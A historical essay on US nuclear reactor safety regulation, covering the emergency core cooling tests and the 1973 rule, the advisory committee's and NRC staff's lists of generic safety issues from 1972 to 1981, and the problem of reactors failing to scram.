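The commission planned to check emergency cooling with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in Idaho. LOFT was a pressurised-water reactor producing 50 megawatts of heat, about one thirty-second of Oyster Creek's output. Researchers would break one of its pipes on purpose and see whether emergency water could cool a real nuclear core. In 1967 the Phillips Petroleum Company, which ran the project, planned to begin the nuclear tests in May 1971. By early 1970 the estimated start had moved to late 1974.

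Some of the delay came from Phillips, which the commission's staff thought had managed the project badly. The commission added to it in 1967 by changing the purpose of the test from watching an unchecked accident to trying out the emergency cooling, so engineers had to redesign the reactor. It then applied strict quality standards to the construction. Money was also short. Annual spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while more went to breeder reactors, the commission's favourite project. Budget officials wondered why the commission needed to spend more on safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe.

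Reactor manufacturers did not want to pay for the research either, because they thought their designs had ample margins. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force, complained that researchers were studying accidents that would almost never happen. "We can't simulate instantaneous double-ended breaks because things don't break that way," he argued. He may well have been right that pipes seldom fail like that, but the manufacturers did not offer to show that a large pipe could never break, and the staff could not rule it out. As long as the staff required emergency cooling for a large break, someone had to find out whether it would work.

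### The semiscale and Oak Ridge tests

Leeper (1973) illustrated the emergency system of a pressurised-water reactor in *Physics Today*. Tanks called accumulators hold water under gas pressure, and high-pressure and low-pressure pumps supply more. When a pipe breaks, the reactor's own water escapes violently and much of it turns to steam, a stage engineers call blowdown. As the pressure drops, the accumulators push water into the reactor. To reach the fuel, this water has to run down a gap between the vessel wall and the core, collect at the bottom, and rise through the core.

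In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over the work from Phillips, ran four tests of this sequence in a small rig called semiscale, which used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Researchers heated the model core, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core. Their preliminary analysis, in February 1971, indicated "little or no cooling" from the emergency water.

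There were good reasons to doubt that a power plant would behave the same way. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. The rig had a single loop of cooling pipe, while commercial plants had two to four. Because the rig's only loop was broken, emergency water could easily escape and had no other route to the core. In a plant with four loops, water could still reach the core through the three intact ones.

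But even if no plant would lose 90 percent of its emergency water, the tests cast doubt on the calculations, because nobody had predicted the result. The same analytical methods supported the claim that emergency cooling would work in full-sized plants, and there was no full-sized test to check that claim. One of the scientists said they were fairly sure they could flood a core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". In March, Price told the committee that his staff no longer knew whether they could testify "with reasonable assurance" about emergency cooling in several plants then under review.

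The cladding results were also worse than expected. Manufacturers claimed that cladding would not fail below 2,700°F, but scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. Industry tests had put the limit on swelling at 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge scientists found that it might exceed 100 percent. Swollen rods could block the channels between them and keep water from reaching the hottest fuel.

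Price set up an internal task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former chairman of the committee. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. Researchers had already taken apart the rig that produced the semiscale results so they could build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it.

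For several months the commission tried to keep the tests quiet. It did not even inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, until two committee members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page on 26 May 1971, and some critics called for all operating plants to shut down. The commission had reasonable objections to the semiscale rig, but its months of silence made them less persuasive.

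### The interim criteria

The commission announced interim criteria on 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished. A plant's owner had to show by calculation that, after a loss-of-coolant accident:

- the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F;
- no more than 1 percent of the cladding would react with water or steam;
- the core would cool before the cladding became brittle.

The commission also required manufacturers to account for the semiscale result by assuming that any emergency water injected during blowdown would bypass the core and leave through the break. They therefore had to treat between a quarter and a third of the total supply as lost.

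The easiest way to lower a calculated temperature is to run the reactor at lower power, because the fuel then holds less heat when the accident starts and produces less afterwards. According to early estimates, the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida would have to cut power by 7 or 8 percent, and Indian Point 2 and the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina by 2 percent. The industry disliked any reduction, but the manufacturers did not consider the criteria unreasonable. Owners of plants licensed before 1968, which had only rudimentary emergency cooling, had until July 1974 to improve it.

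Walker thinks the commission acted quickly mainly for political reasons. Congressional hearings on licensing were about to start, and President Nixon was promoting the breeder reactor. But the commission also had a practical problem, because more than fifty applications were under review. Intervenors, the outside parties who contested licences at hearings, were already using emergency cooling as an argument. Without a common standard, each licensing board would have to judge for itself whether the same computer programs were reliable, and boards could reach different conclusions about very similar plants. In Seaborg's words, the commission had "an immediate problem to solve" with the boards' attitudes.

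In its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), the committee recalled that it had supported the criteria as "an interim solution only". It found that some of the assumptions were clearly conservative, meaning that they made the calculated accident worse than a real one would be, but that others might not be. On balance, it thought they were conservative enough for plants like those already approved. But it pointed out that the calculations were of little use for designing something better. It particularly wanted designs that ruled out "steam binding", in which steam trapped in the pipes holds back the water rising through the core.

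Other experts were less satisfied. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the commission that his staff doubted whether a limit of 2,300°F would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted no new operating licences until the matter was resolved. Then in December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point 2 decided that it did not have enough information to grant one, given the doubts about emergency cooling and the criteria. The commission had issued the criteria to settle such questions for the boards, and now other intervenors could challenge the criteria too.

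### One hearing for all plants

By then the commission had called a single rulemaking hearing, docket RM-50-1, to decide whether to keep the criteria or replace them. It opened in January 1972 and lasted 125 days. The main participants were the regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors, who represented about sixty organisations and individuals. The commission let them question each other's witnesses as an experiment, although it did not have to in a rulemaking.

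According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the staff presented thirteen witnesses in support of its position. It also called five from Oak Ridge and seven from the Aerojet Nuclear Company, some of whom at first disagreed with parts of it. The views of two staff members who largely opposed the original position also went on the record. Walker found a similar split in Hanauer's task force. Most members thought the calculations confirmed that the designs were conservative. The others argued that the computer programs were unproven and unreliable on important points, and that only more experiments could show whether they applied to real plants. The intervenors had more than fifty days to question witnesses, and the commission released internal memoranda it could have kept private.

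In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a short letter to the commission's chairman, the committee insisted that its advice should reach the public only as written reports expressing a consensus. The intervenors wanted all fifteen members to testify at the hearing. The commission refused but agreed to written questions. The intervenors submitted 86, and the hearing board allowed fifteen, plus three more with limits or conditions.

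The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) acknowledged under oath that the main heat-transfer experiments did not demonstrate that emergency cooling worked, because they tested only part of the process. It agreed that one important assumption in the calculations, that flow through the hottest part of the core would be 0.8 times the average, was arbitrary. It listed thirteen aspects of the approved methods that nobody had proved to be conservative, including the treatment of decay heat, brittle cladding and the flow of water out of the break. It also agreed that nobody could formally calculate the overall margin without knowing the uncertainty in each part.

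Even so, the committee believed there was reasonable assurance that current plants could operate safely under the interim criteria. A calculation with some unproven steps can still overstate the danger if its other assumptions are pessimistic enough. But whether these assumptions were pessimistic enough was a matter of judgement, and the intervenors could fairly point out that the committee had no number to support its judgement.

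The commission and the hearing board excluded the questions of what might break a pipe and how likely a break was. The staff defended these rulings by saying that the rule assumed the accident had already happened. The exclusions kept the hearing manageable, but they also prevented anyone from using it to argue that the accident was too unlikely to justify the cost, or likely enough to justify more protection.

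A single hearing suited this problem much better than dozens of separate ones would have, because many plants shared the same disputed calculations and the same few experts who understood them. It also gave the critics access to far more documents and witnesses than any licensing board was likely to provide. The main drawback was that plants kept running under the interim criteria for two years while the experts argued over whether those criteria were good enough.

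Ralph Nader and other petitioners asked the commission to shut down twenty of these plants or reduce their power, and went to court when it refused. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal. The petitioners relied partly on critical testimony from the rulemaking. The judges pointed out that if such testimony were enough to close plants, the commission could never hold a hearing on stricter standards without risking the closure of every existing plant. This is a sensible reason to let plants run during a rulemaking, but only if the interim standard is reasonably safe. The court accepted the commission's finding that it was.

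### The final rule

In April 1973 the staff proposed stricter criteria. The committee found them acceptable in its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) but still cared more about improving equipment than calculations. It wanted cooling systems with so much spare flow that nobody would need complex analysis to show they were adequate. It recommended significantly better emergency cooling for all plants whose owners applied for construction permits after 7 January 1972, even if the existing designs met the criteria.

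The commissioners issued their decision on 28 December 1973, with a 140-page opinion, and the *Federal Register* of 4 January 1974 carried the rule. Section 50.46 of the regulations set five limits on what an owner's calculations could show after a loss-of-coolant accident:

- The cladding can get no hotter than 2,200°F.
- Oxidation can consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
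- The reaction of cladding with water or steam can produce no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- After the first emergency is over, the system must keep the core acceptably cool for as long as decay heat requires.

The lower temperature and the new oxidation limit both came from experiments on brittle zirconium. Oxidation matters because damage to the cladding depends on time as well as temperature. The rule requires owners to calculate it with an equation that Louis Baker and Louis Just published in 1962:

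w² = 33.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> × t × e<sup>−45,500/RT</sup>

Here w is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre, t is the time in seconds, T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and R is the gas constant, 1.987. If the cladding is 0.025 inches thick and steam reaches only the outside, the two minutes at 2,500°F in the Oak Ridge tests would consume about 14 percent of the thickness, and the thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F about 12 percent. The two exposures do similar damage, yet the second would pass any of the temperature limits. If the cladding had burst at the start, the owner would also have to count oxidation on the inside, which would roughly double both figures and put them over 17 percent.

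An appendix to the regulations, Appendix K, specified how to do the rest of the calculation. Many of its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic:

- The reactor has been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, and its fission products give off 20 percent more heat than the proposed industry standard predicted.
- The owner must consider a range of pipe breaks, up to a double-ended break of the largest pipe, and assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment.
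- In a pressurised-water reactor with a break in an inlet pipe, emergency water injected during the bypass period does not count.
- When water rises through the core of a pressurised-water reactor at less than an inch per second, only steam cools the fuel.

If the standard method gave 112 megawatts of decay heat for a plant like Oyster Creek, its owner would have to assume 1.02 × 1.2 × 112, or about 137 megawatts. The commission thought its treatment of cooling during blowdown added several hundred degrees of margin. It also dropped the arbitrary 0.8 and made owners calculate the flow through the hottest part of the core. Owners now had to allow for swollen and burst cladding too.

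The rule applied to existing plants, whose owners had six months to submit new calculations and any resulting operating limits, although they could ask for more time. According to NRC records, subcommittees of the advisory committee met with each of the four manufacturers in the spring of 1974 to discuss their calculations. So plants were still reviewed individually, but reviewers could now check each one against an agreed standard without first having to decide on one.

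The commission defined a loss-of-coolant accident as a break in a pipe, so the rule did not cover a burst pressure vessel, the subject of the committee's 1965 letter. It also did not cover a core that had already melted. The rule made a meltdown less likely, but it did not provide the second line of defence that the committee had asked for in its withheld letter.

### LOFT's results and later changes to the rule

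LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in late 1978, nearly five years after the commission adopted the rule. The Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site reports that the fuel reached only about 1,000°F and that emergency water restored cooling in 44 seconds. The computer model had predicted that the fuel could reach 1,350°F and that the water would restore cooling within 90 seconds.

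This was good evidence that the semiscale tests had exaggerated the problem and that the calculations erred on the safe side. But it was one test in a small reactor, so it could not give the exact margin in a plant many times larger. Walker concludes that the open questions about emergency cooling turned out to be resolvable with enough time, money and effort. If LOFT had kept to its original schedule, the commission could have had results from a nuclear core before the hearing began.

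As researchers learned more, the pessimistic assumptions became harder to justify. In the 1980s NRC staff asked the commissioners, in *Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in Appendix K and Section 50.46*, to consider updating the rule to reflect the new research and letting owners correct their models without redoing the whole analysis. The revision that the NRC put to the committee in 1988 kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent, but let owners use realistic models instead of those in Appendix K if they also analysed the uncertainty of the whole calculation. In its 1972 answers to the intervenors, the committee had recommended both realistic calculations and more analysis of errors.

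Some of the new research found further ways in which an accident could make zirconium cladding brittle, so the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). The staff then drafted a final version, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, while still discussing how one of its options would apply to new reactor designs.

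The old limits on temperature and oxidation were still in the regulations in 2025, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published notice of a petition to abolish them. The petitioner cited German practice and wanted instead to limit the share of fuel rods that could rupture to 1 percent after a small break and 10 percent after a large one. Section 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, fifty-two years after it took effect.

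## The lists of generic items, 1972 to 1980

The emergency cooling hearing dealt with one shared problem at great length, but most of the others had no hearing of their own. The committee raised them in its letters on particular plants and had no list of them until it published one in December 1972. It had updated that list six times by March 1979. Meanwhile, the regulatory staff built a longer list, with schedules and people assigned to the work, and the committee had to decide whether its own was still worth keeping.

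### The standing paragraph

Before the committee had a list, its letters included a general paragraph, quoted in *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1972), about other problems of large water reactors that the staff and the committee had already identified and cited. In it, the committee advised the staff and the applicant to deal with these problems "as suitable approaches are developed".

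This saved repetition and let the committee concentrate on problems that were new or especially important. But the paragraph did not name the older problems. To identify them, a licensing board or a member of the public would have had to search the committee's earlier letters, then work out which problems applied to this plant and which the staff had since settled. The paragraph also did not set a date or define a suitable approach. A problem was therefore most visible when it was new. After a few letters, the committee could stop naming it and cover it only in the general paragraph, whether or not anyone had solved it.

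### The list of 18 December 1972

Chester Siess, then the committee's chairman, sent the first list to James Schlesinger, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. It contained 47 items, 25 of them resolved and 22 pending. For each resolved item the committee gave the action that had closed it:

| What closed the item | Number of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safety guide (later called a regulatory guide) | 13 | Enough water pressure at the inlets of the emergency cooling pumps |
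| A position agreed by the committee and the staff | 4 | Seven days' fuel for the emergency diesel generators |
| The industry code for pressure vessels | 3 | Inspection of the reactor's cooling system during its life |
| Regulations, together with industry codes or standards | 3 | Tracking the embrittlement of the pressure vessel |
| A guide to start-up programmes | 1 | Tests before a plant begins to operate |
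| Tests and operating experience | 1 | Stability of the jet pumps in boiling-water reactors |

More than half of the resolved items depended mainly on guides, which are not binding. Only three depended on regulations, and for two of those, one of the appendices the committee cited was still only a commission proposal. Some of the agreed positions did not yet exist as documents. One concerned operating a reactor while another was being built at the same site. In April 1976 the committee still listed that item as resolved, with a note that a position "will be prepared".

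The 22 pending items included thermal shock to the pressure vessel, emergency core cooling, failure to shut down, and "common mode" failures, in which one cause disables several pieces of equipment at once. The staff was already drafting a guide for some items, while nobody had established that others needed any requirement.

The committee could list only items it had already cited in a letter on a plant or a related matter. The staff had other generic items, and in its third status report (1975) the committee warned readers not to treat the list as complete. Requiring a letter gave every item a source that people could look up, but it kept out some of the committee's own concerns. In June 1977, for example, Bender wrote to the staff about systems interaction, in which trouble in one plant system affects the safety of another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Program for the Resolution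 of Generic Issues* (1978) shows that the committee had raised this issue only in a memorandum, so it was not on the committee's list, although the staff later counted it among the most serious issues.

Until an item was resolved for all plants, the staff and the committee continued to consider it case by case. This let licensing continue during the technical work. But listing an item did not assign anyone to resolve it, and the list had no deadlines or budget.

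### Seven reports

The committee kept the same title for every update and added to the list as it went:

| Status report | Items resolved | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. December 1972 | 25 | First list, with 22 items pending |
| 2. February 1974 | 30 | Emergency cooling in existing plants listed as resolved; 29 pending |
| 3. March 1975 | 37 | Explicit rule that items come from the committee's own letters; 27 pending |
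| 4. April 1976 | 41 | Short descriptions of the pending items; new definition of "resolved"; 31 pending |
| 5. February 1977 | 45 | Fire protection and instruments for following an accident listed as resolved |
| 6. November 1977 | 48 | Priorities for the pending items |
| 7. March 1979 | 52 | A single numbering from 1 to 77, without priorities; 25 pending |

In a little over six years the number of resolved items more than doubled, but the number pending also rose slightly. Part of the growth came from dividing items. After the emergency cooling rule, for instance, the committee counted emergency cooling as resolved for existing plants but kept it open for future ones, because it still wanted better equipment. Ten of the 22 items pending on the first list were still open, at least in part, on the seventh list of March 1979, which Major reproduces.

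Some of these were technically hard. One was the danger that a steam turbine might break up and throw pieces of its heavy discs into safety equipment. The committee's fourth status report (1976) divided this into three questions:

- How often do turbines fail? Past failures suggested a probability of about one in 10,000. The industry predicted a much lower figure because it had improved its materials and designs, but the committee kept to the historical one.
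- How likely is a piece to hit something important? At plants with badly oriented turbines, the chance of a hit from a piece on a low path was unacceptably high.
- Would the piece get through the wall? There were few experiments with large, irregular pieces, and most of the usual formulas did not apply to them.

A single answer could not cover all plants, because the second question depended on each plant's layout. The committee thought some experiments might settle the third question for older plants with badly placed turbines.

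Other items had little support. The committee wanted studies of whether a strong earthquake should shut a reactor down automatically. If the shaking then broke a pipe, a core that had been shut down several seconds earlier would be much easier to cool. Opponents wanted to keep plants supplying electricity after a severe earthquake, when people might need it. In 1972 the committee wrote that further studies were "required to establish need", and it used the same words in November 1977. By then it had given the item a fairly low priority, so the lack of progress was not necessarily a failure. But until the 1977 report, readers could not tell such an item from an urgent one.

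The committee added priorities in its sixth status report (1977) because people had asked for them. According to the committee's *Notice of Meeting* (1978), its subcommittee on generic items reviewed the sixth report's items that December at a meeting where members of the public could make statements.

### What "resolved" meant

In 1972 "resolved" meant that the committee and the staff had reached a specific conclusion or policy decision. The committee was then satisfied "in a generic sense", although further improvements might be worthwhile and requirements might differ from plant to plant. In its second status report (1974), the committee added that resolution did not mean "that experience has been satisfactory".

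The definition of "resolved" became much weaker in April 1976. The committee said it had resolved some items only in an "administrative sense", before anyone had completed the technical evaluation or put a solution satisfactorily into practice. Its example was failure to shut down, which it had listed as resolved since 1974. It had resolved other items in a narrow sense, while recognising that parts of the problem needed more work. It also dropped the earlier statement that it was satisfied. The committee was now more candid about how little the word guaranteed, but "resolved" covered both problems that engineers had solved and problems on which officials had only agreed a position.

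The committee was stricter than the staff about calling an item resolved. In the same report it named nine items that the staff considered resolved and the committee did not, because the staff had not adequately documented its positions or obtained the committee's approval. By November 1977 the committee had accepted documents on five of the nine, although the one on instruments to detect damaged fuel covered only limited damage. The other four items were still pending in 1979. A second list was useful here because the staff had to write down why a question was closed.

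The committee did not always apply its own test so well. In February 1977 it listed fire protection as resolved, citing a staff position and Regulatory Guide 1.120. By 1980, according to Major, the staff had suspended work on that guide because the committee had concerns about it.

On 28 March 1979, a week after the seventh report, an accident badly damaged the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That autumn the committee went back through its list and decided that 21 of the 52 resolved items needed no action. It wanted follow-up on the other 31, ranging from a note to the staff to a review by a subcommittee. One of the 31 was hydrogen control after a loss-of-coolant accident, which had been listed as resolved since 1972. The limits in the guide on the subject were based on the assumption that emergency cooling would work, but at Three Mile Island the system "was not permitted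 to do its job", and the accident generated a large amount of hydrogen.

In January 1980 Paul Shewmon, a metallurgist on the committee, wrote a letter titled "When Is An Unresolved Safety Issue Resolved?" about the toughness of pressure vessel steel. In 1972 the committee had listed two items on the subject as resolved, but it still listed thermal shock as pending, and the staff had made vessel toughness one of its own unresolved issues. A utility, a critic and a licensing board could each have cited an official document and reached a different conclusion about whether the question was closed. Major thought the letter's general point applied to every generic item.

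### The staff's own programme

On 8 October 1976 the NRC's commissioners ordered the staff to plan how it would resolve generic issues, with schedules, priorities and estimates of the people needed. The order came out of work on the agency's budget. Later that year the staff also published its discussion of 27 technical issues whose priority, progress or resolution at least one staff member considered unsatisfactory.

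A task force designed the programme in early 1977. The four divisions of the reactor office then proposed more than 130 tasks for the highest priority and more than 225 for the next. A steering committee, made up of the office's deputy director and the four division directors, combined proposals that overlapped and removed those outside the programme's scope, such as questions that called for a policy decision. That left 133 tasks in four categories:

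- Category A (41 tasks) deserved priority in people or money. Resolving such a task could significantly improve public safety or have a significant effect on licensing.
- Category B (72 tasks) was important for continued safety, but either it could wait or it mattered less than Category A.
- Category C (17 tasks) had little direct or immediate importance for safety, but might improve the staff's understanding or refine the licensing process.
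- Category D (3 tasks) did not justify any people or money.

The boundary between Categories A and B was partly subjective. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, quotes a licensing board's complaint that the word "lesser" had no fixed meaning. The board pointed out that a Category B item could be "only a scintilla less significant" than a Category A item, though it did not expect this.

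The categories determined how work was allocated. Each Category A task had a manager and an action plan that described the problem, the approach, the staff and money needed, and the schedule. Any delay to the schedule required the explicit approval of the steering committee's chairman. The Advisory Committee's list had no comparable arrangements. But by the end of 1977 the steering committee had approved plans for only 32 of the 41 Category A tasks, and the staff expected to start fewer than 15 of the Category B tasks in the coming year.

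The staff first had to judge whether a new problem needed immediate action. In 1975, for example, boiling-water reactors had to run at lower power because of wear in the metal boxes around their fuel. A problem entered the programme only if the staff had decided that plants could safely keep operating, and that the agency could keep licensing them, during the longer study. This was a sensible way to separate urgent problems from the rest, but delaying work on the others was safe only if the staff's first judgement was right.

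### Section 210 and the 17 unresolved safety issues

In December 1977, Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. The section required the NRC to make a plan for "specification and analysis of unresolved safety issues" and to take whatever action was necessary to correct them. The plan was due on 1 January 1978, less than three weeks later, and the NRC had to report progress every year. The members of the House and Senate who negotiated the final text also wanted timetables, cost estimates, and the priority of each issue with the reasons for it.

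The staff met the deadline by sending Congress the programme it already had. The staff explained that the programme was much broader than Section 210 required, because it also covered environmental questions, improvements to licensing, and requirements that might be needlessly strict. The staff used "generic safety issues" and "unresolved safety issues" as two names for the same group. The law did not define either term, although Major's memorandum later attributed the NRC's definition to Section 210.

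The staff chose a narrower meaning in November 1978. Edson Case, the steering committee's chairman, described the process in *Summary of Technical Activities Steering Committee Meetings Numbers 12 and 13* (1979). Under a trial definition, an issue counted as an unresolved safety issue if it affected several plants and was likely to need action, either because it might have greatly reduced the protection of the public or because action might make plants significantly safer than those the NRC was then licensing. An advisory group compared the programme's issues with this definition, and eleven days after adopting it the committee had a list of 14.

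The NRC's final definition was based instead on doubts about existing requirements, so it no longer covered an issue merely because a change might make plants safer than the current standard. According to an NRC transcript of a later briefing, a staff member reminded the commissioners that they had reviewed this wording carefully.

The first official set had 17 issues, including three that were not among the original 14:

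- Weak or cracked metal: the toughness of pressure vessels, excessive pressure in cold vessels, the tubes in steam generators, the supports of steam generators and coolant pumps, and cracks in the nozzles and in the pipes of boiling-water reactors.
- Sudden loads: slugs of water striking pipes ("water hammer"), uneven forces on the cooling system after a pipe break, pressure and movement of water in the containments of boiling-water reactors, earthquakes, and heavy objects moved near spent fuel.
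- Cooling after shutdown: the removal of decay heat, the loss of all alternating-current power ("station blackout"), and the emergency sump, the pit from which pumps draw water after a loss-of-coolant accident.
- Control and equipment: failure to shut down, electrical equipment that might not survive an accident, and systems interaction.

Some of these had been on the committee's resolved list for years. In Major's comparison, five of the 17 corresponded only to items that the committee already listed as resolved. One of the five was the emergency sump, which matched the first item on the 1972 list, the pressure at the inlets of the emergency pumps. When the committee closed that item with a guide on the pumps, it also took a broader question off the list, whether the sump would supply the pumps reliably. The staff was now asking that question.

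According to the law journal note, the staff narrowed more than a hundred issues to 17. It combined the categories A to D with two other classifications, one by type of activity and one by estimated risk, and selected from the issues that ranked high enough on all three. The NRC reasoned that Congress had meant issues with "potentially significant public safety implications". It continued to study many of the rest but did not consider them serious enough for the label.

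Robert Pollard, a former NRC engineer who had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, told a Senate subcommittee in 1979 that the staff had shortened the list by "a series of disingenuous techniques". He also quoted the committee's definition of resolution in an "administrative sense". His suspicion was understandable, because the staff had used the two terms interchangeably in January 1978, and within a year most of the issues no longer qualified. The label also affected licensing. The staff had to explain in a plant's safety evaluation how the plant could operate despite open issues, but only for issues that met that test of significance. According to the journal note, the staff avoided this duty for most generic issues by deciding that they did not meet the test.

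Still, the shorter list of 17 was reasonable as a set of priorities. Some of the 133 tasks had little to do with safety, and reporting them all as unresolved safety issues would have made it harder for Congress to see which mattered most. The number 17 was misleading only if people took it for the number of safety questions the NRC had not answered.

By July 1980 the staff counted five and a half of the 17 as resolved. The half was one part of the work on containments. For two of the resolved ones, excessive vessel pressure and the removal of decay heat, the document the staff cited as the resolution dated from before the steering committee selected them.

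### One list or two

In June 1980 Siess, who had signed the first list, proposed that the committee abolish its own list and use the staff's. The committee could then follow the staff's progress and still review each resolution, without "the chore" of producing reports. He also made suggestions in case the members preferred to keep their list. A subcommittee took up the matter in July.

There was a good case for merging the two lists. The committee's members worked part-time and could not do the research needed to close an item. The staff had engineers and action plans, and its list included problems that the committee's rule excluded. Keeping two lists also meant keeping two sets of names and numbers, and the committee and the staff sometimes disagreed on whether a problem was resolved.

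Those differences of opinion were also the best reason to keep a separate list. The nine disputed items of 1976 had shown that the committee could publicly withhold its agreement. The committee and the staff also sometimes set different priorities. Major's memorandum lists grades from both for 20 of the pending items, and 12 of them match. Most of the others differ by only one category, but the committee put emergency cooling for future plants, one of its long-standing concerns, in Category A, while the staff put it in Category D.

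The staff's programme also had no obvious place for policy questions. In 1966 the committee recommended that the staff thoroughly review every operating reactor at regular intervals, later specified as ten years. The committee put this recommendation on its list in 1974 and still considered it open in 1979. The staff treated it as a policy matter outside the programme, although they had begun reviewing some older plants. After Three Mile Island, the staff moved people from other generic work to the lessons of the accident. Major reported that, for the time being, only the unresolved safety issues would receive any attention.

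The committee decided to stop keeping a separate list in March 1981, six days after a subcommittee had agreed the change with the staff. In its last letter titled *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1981), it told the NRC's chairman of the decision and said it would also stop citing items from such a list in its letters on new plants. It now thought the staff's procedures let it take enough part in choosing new issues, following the work and reviewing the results. It found its own list "adequately covered" by the staff's and the two sets of priorities closely parallel. That was true of most items, but not of emergency cooling for future plants. It also understood that the staff planned to rank the remaining issues and work on them as resources became available. The committee would still recommend additions to the staff's list, and it expected to review each resolution.

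The staff had more ways to close issues than the committee did. Even so, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, found that some high-priority safety issues had remained open for nearly twenty years.

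## Reactors that fail to shut down, and licensing with an issue still open

One problem on both lists was the anticipated transient without scram, in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down after an expected disturbance. A consultant to the committee raised it in 1969, and the NRC did not adopt a rule until 1984. Meanwhile, the staff and the industry argued, with very little evidence, over how likely such a failure was, and the government kept licensing reactors. The hearing boards had to decide how licensing could be justified while the question was open.

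### What happens if the rods stay out

Transients are common, such as when a pump stops, a valve closes, or the plant loses its connection to the grid. Normally the control rods enter the core within seconds, so the standby cooling systems only have to remove decay heat. If the rods stay out, the core can produce much more heat than those systems can remove.

In a pressurised-water reactor, a loss of the main feedwater is one of the worst cases. According to NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), the accident would develop as follows:

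1. The steam generators, which take heat out of the reactor's water, generally boil dry in less than two minutes.
2. The reactor's water heats up and expands, and the pressure climbs very quickly from its normal level of about 2,250 pounds per square inch.
3. Hotter water usually slows the chain reaction and so lowers the power. Early in a fuel cycle this effect can be too weak, and the pressure may then pass 3,200 pounds per square inch. The staff assumed that valves might deform and stop working above that level.
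4. To stop the fission, operators have to pump in water containing boron. If the pressure stays too high for the pumps, coolant escapes through the safety valves until the core is uncovered.

If the operators did nothing, the pressure would pass the limit in 47 to 100 seconds, depending on the manufacturer.

In a boiling-water reactor, relief valves send excess steam into a large pool of water in the containment. As the pool nears boiling, it condenses less steam, so the pressure in the containment rises, and eventually the pumps that cool the pool fail. The containment could break while the core is still intact. NRC staff estimated in 1983 that operators would have about two minutes to start injecting boron if valves had cut the reactor off from its condenser, and about 17 minutes otherwise.

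A few stuck rods would not cause any of this. In *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (NUREG-0460, 1978), the NRC staff expected that inserting about 20 percent of the rods would be enough to keep the pressure within limits, and that inserting 50 percent almost certainly would. They were worried about a single cause that could keep most of the rods from going in.

### How one cause can defeat spare equipment

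Suppose a shutdown signal goes to two breakers, either of which can release the rods, and each breaker fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both breakers fail once in a million demands. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as bad maintenance, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A third identical breaker would hardly help, because the same maintenance would probably disable it too. Engineers used to call this a common mode failure and now usually call it a common cause failure.

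The staff's main example came from Kahl, a small boiling-water reactor in Germany whose shutdown system General Electric had supplied. Electric coils held the system's relay contacts closed, and cutting the power was supposed to open them and trigger a scram. The plant replaced all of these relays with new ones, but the manufacturer had moved production to another factory, which did not heat the relays' protective coating enough to cure it. In service, the warmth of the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts shut. The new relays had worked when the plant tested them before restarting, because the fault took about two weeks of operation to develop. A later routine test showed that every relay had failed. Staff at the Monticello plant in Minnesota found the same fault in some of their relays before the reactor started up.

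The Kahl system was designed to be fail-safe, and it had spare relays, a good operating history and a test programme. It still failed, because all the relays were of the same make and worked in the same way. More testing might not have helped much. NRC staff later pointed out that if tests could not detect 10 percent of common mode failures, testing much more often would have little effect on overall reliability. They thought the best protection was diversity, or using equipment of different design and manufacture for the same job.

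### From the committee's first questions to WASH-1270

Stephen Hanauer, who joined the committee in 1965, was among the first to press the point. In *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2018) recounts that Hanauer argued in reviews during 1966 and 1967 for separating the instruments that control a reactor from those that shut it down. An experimental reactor in Idaho had an accident in 1958 because one system did both jobs. In *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, Lochbaum (2015) quotes a committee letter of December 1967 that called the existing protection system design "unsatisfactory". In February 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, pointed out that a common cause could prevent a scram during an ordinary transient.

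The staff asked the manufacturers to study the question. The manufacturers reported that such a failure was extremely unlikely but could burst the reactor vessel or its piping. After that, the argument was mostly about how likely the failure was.

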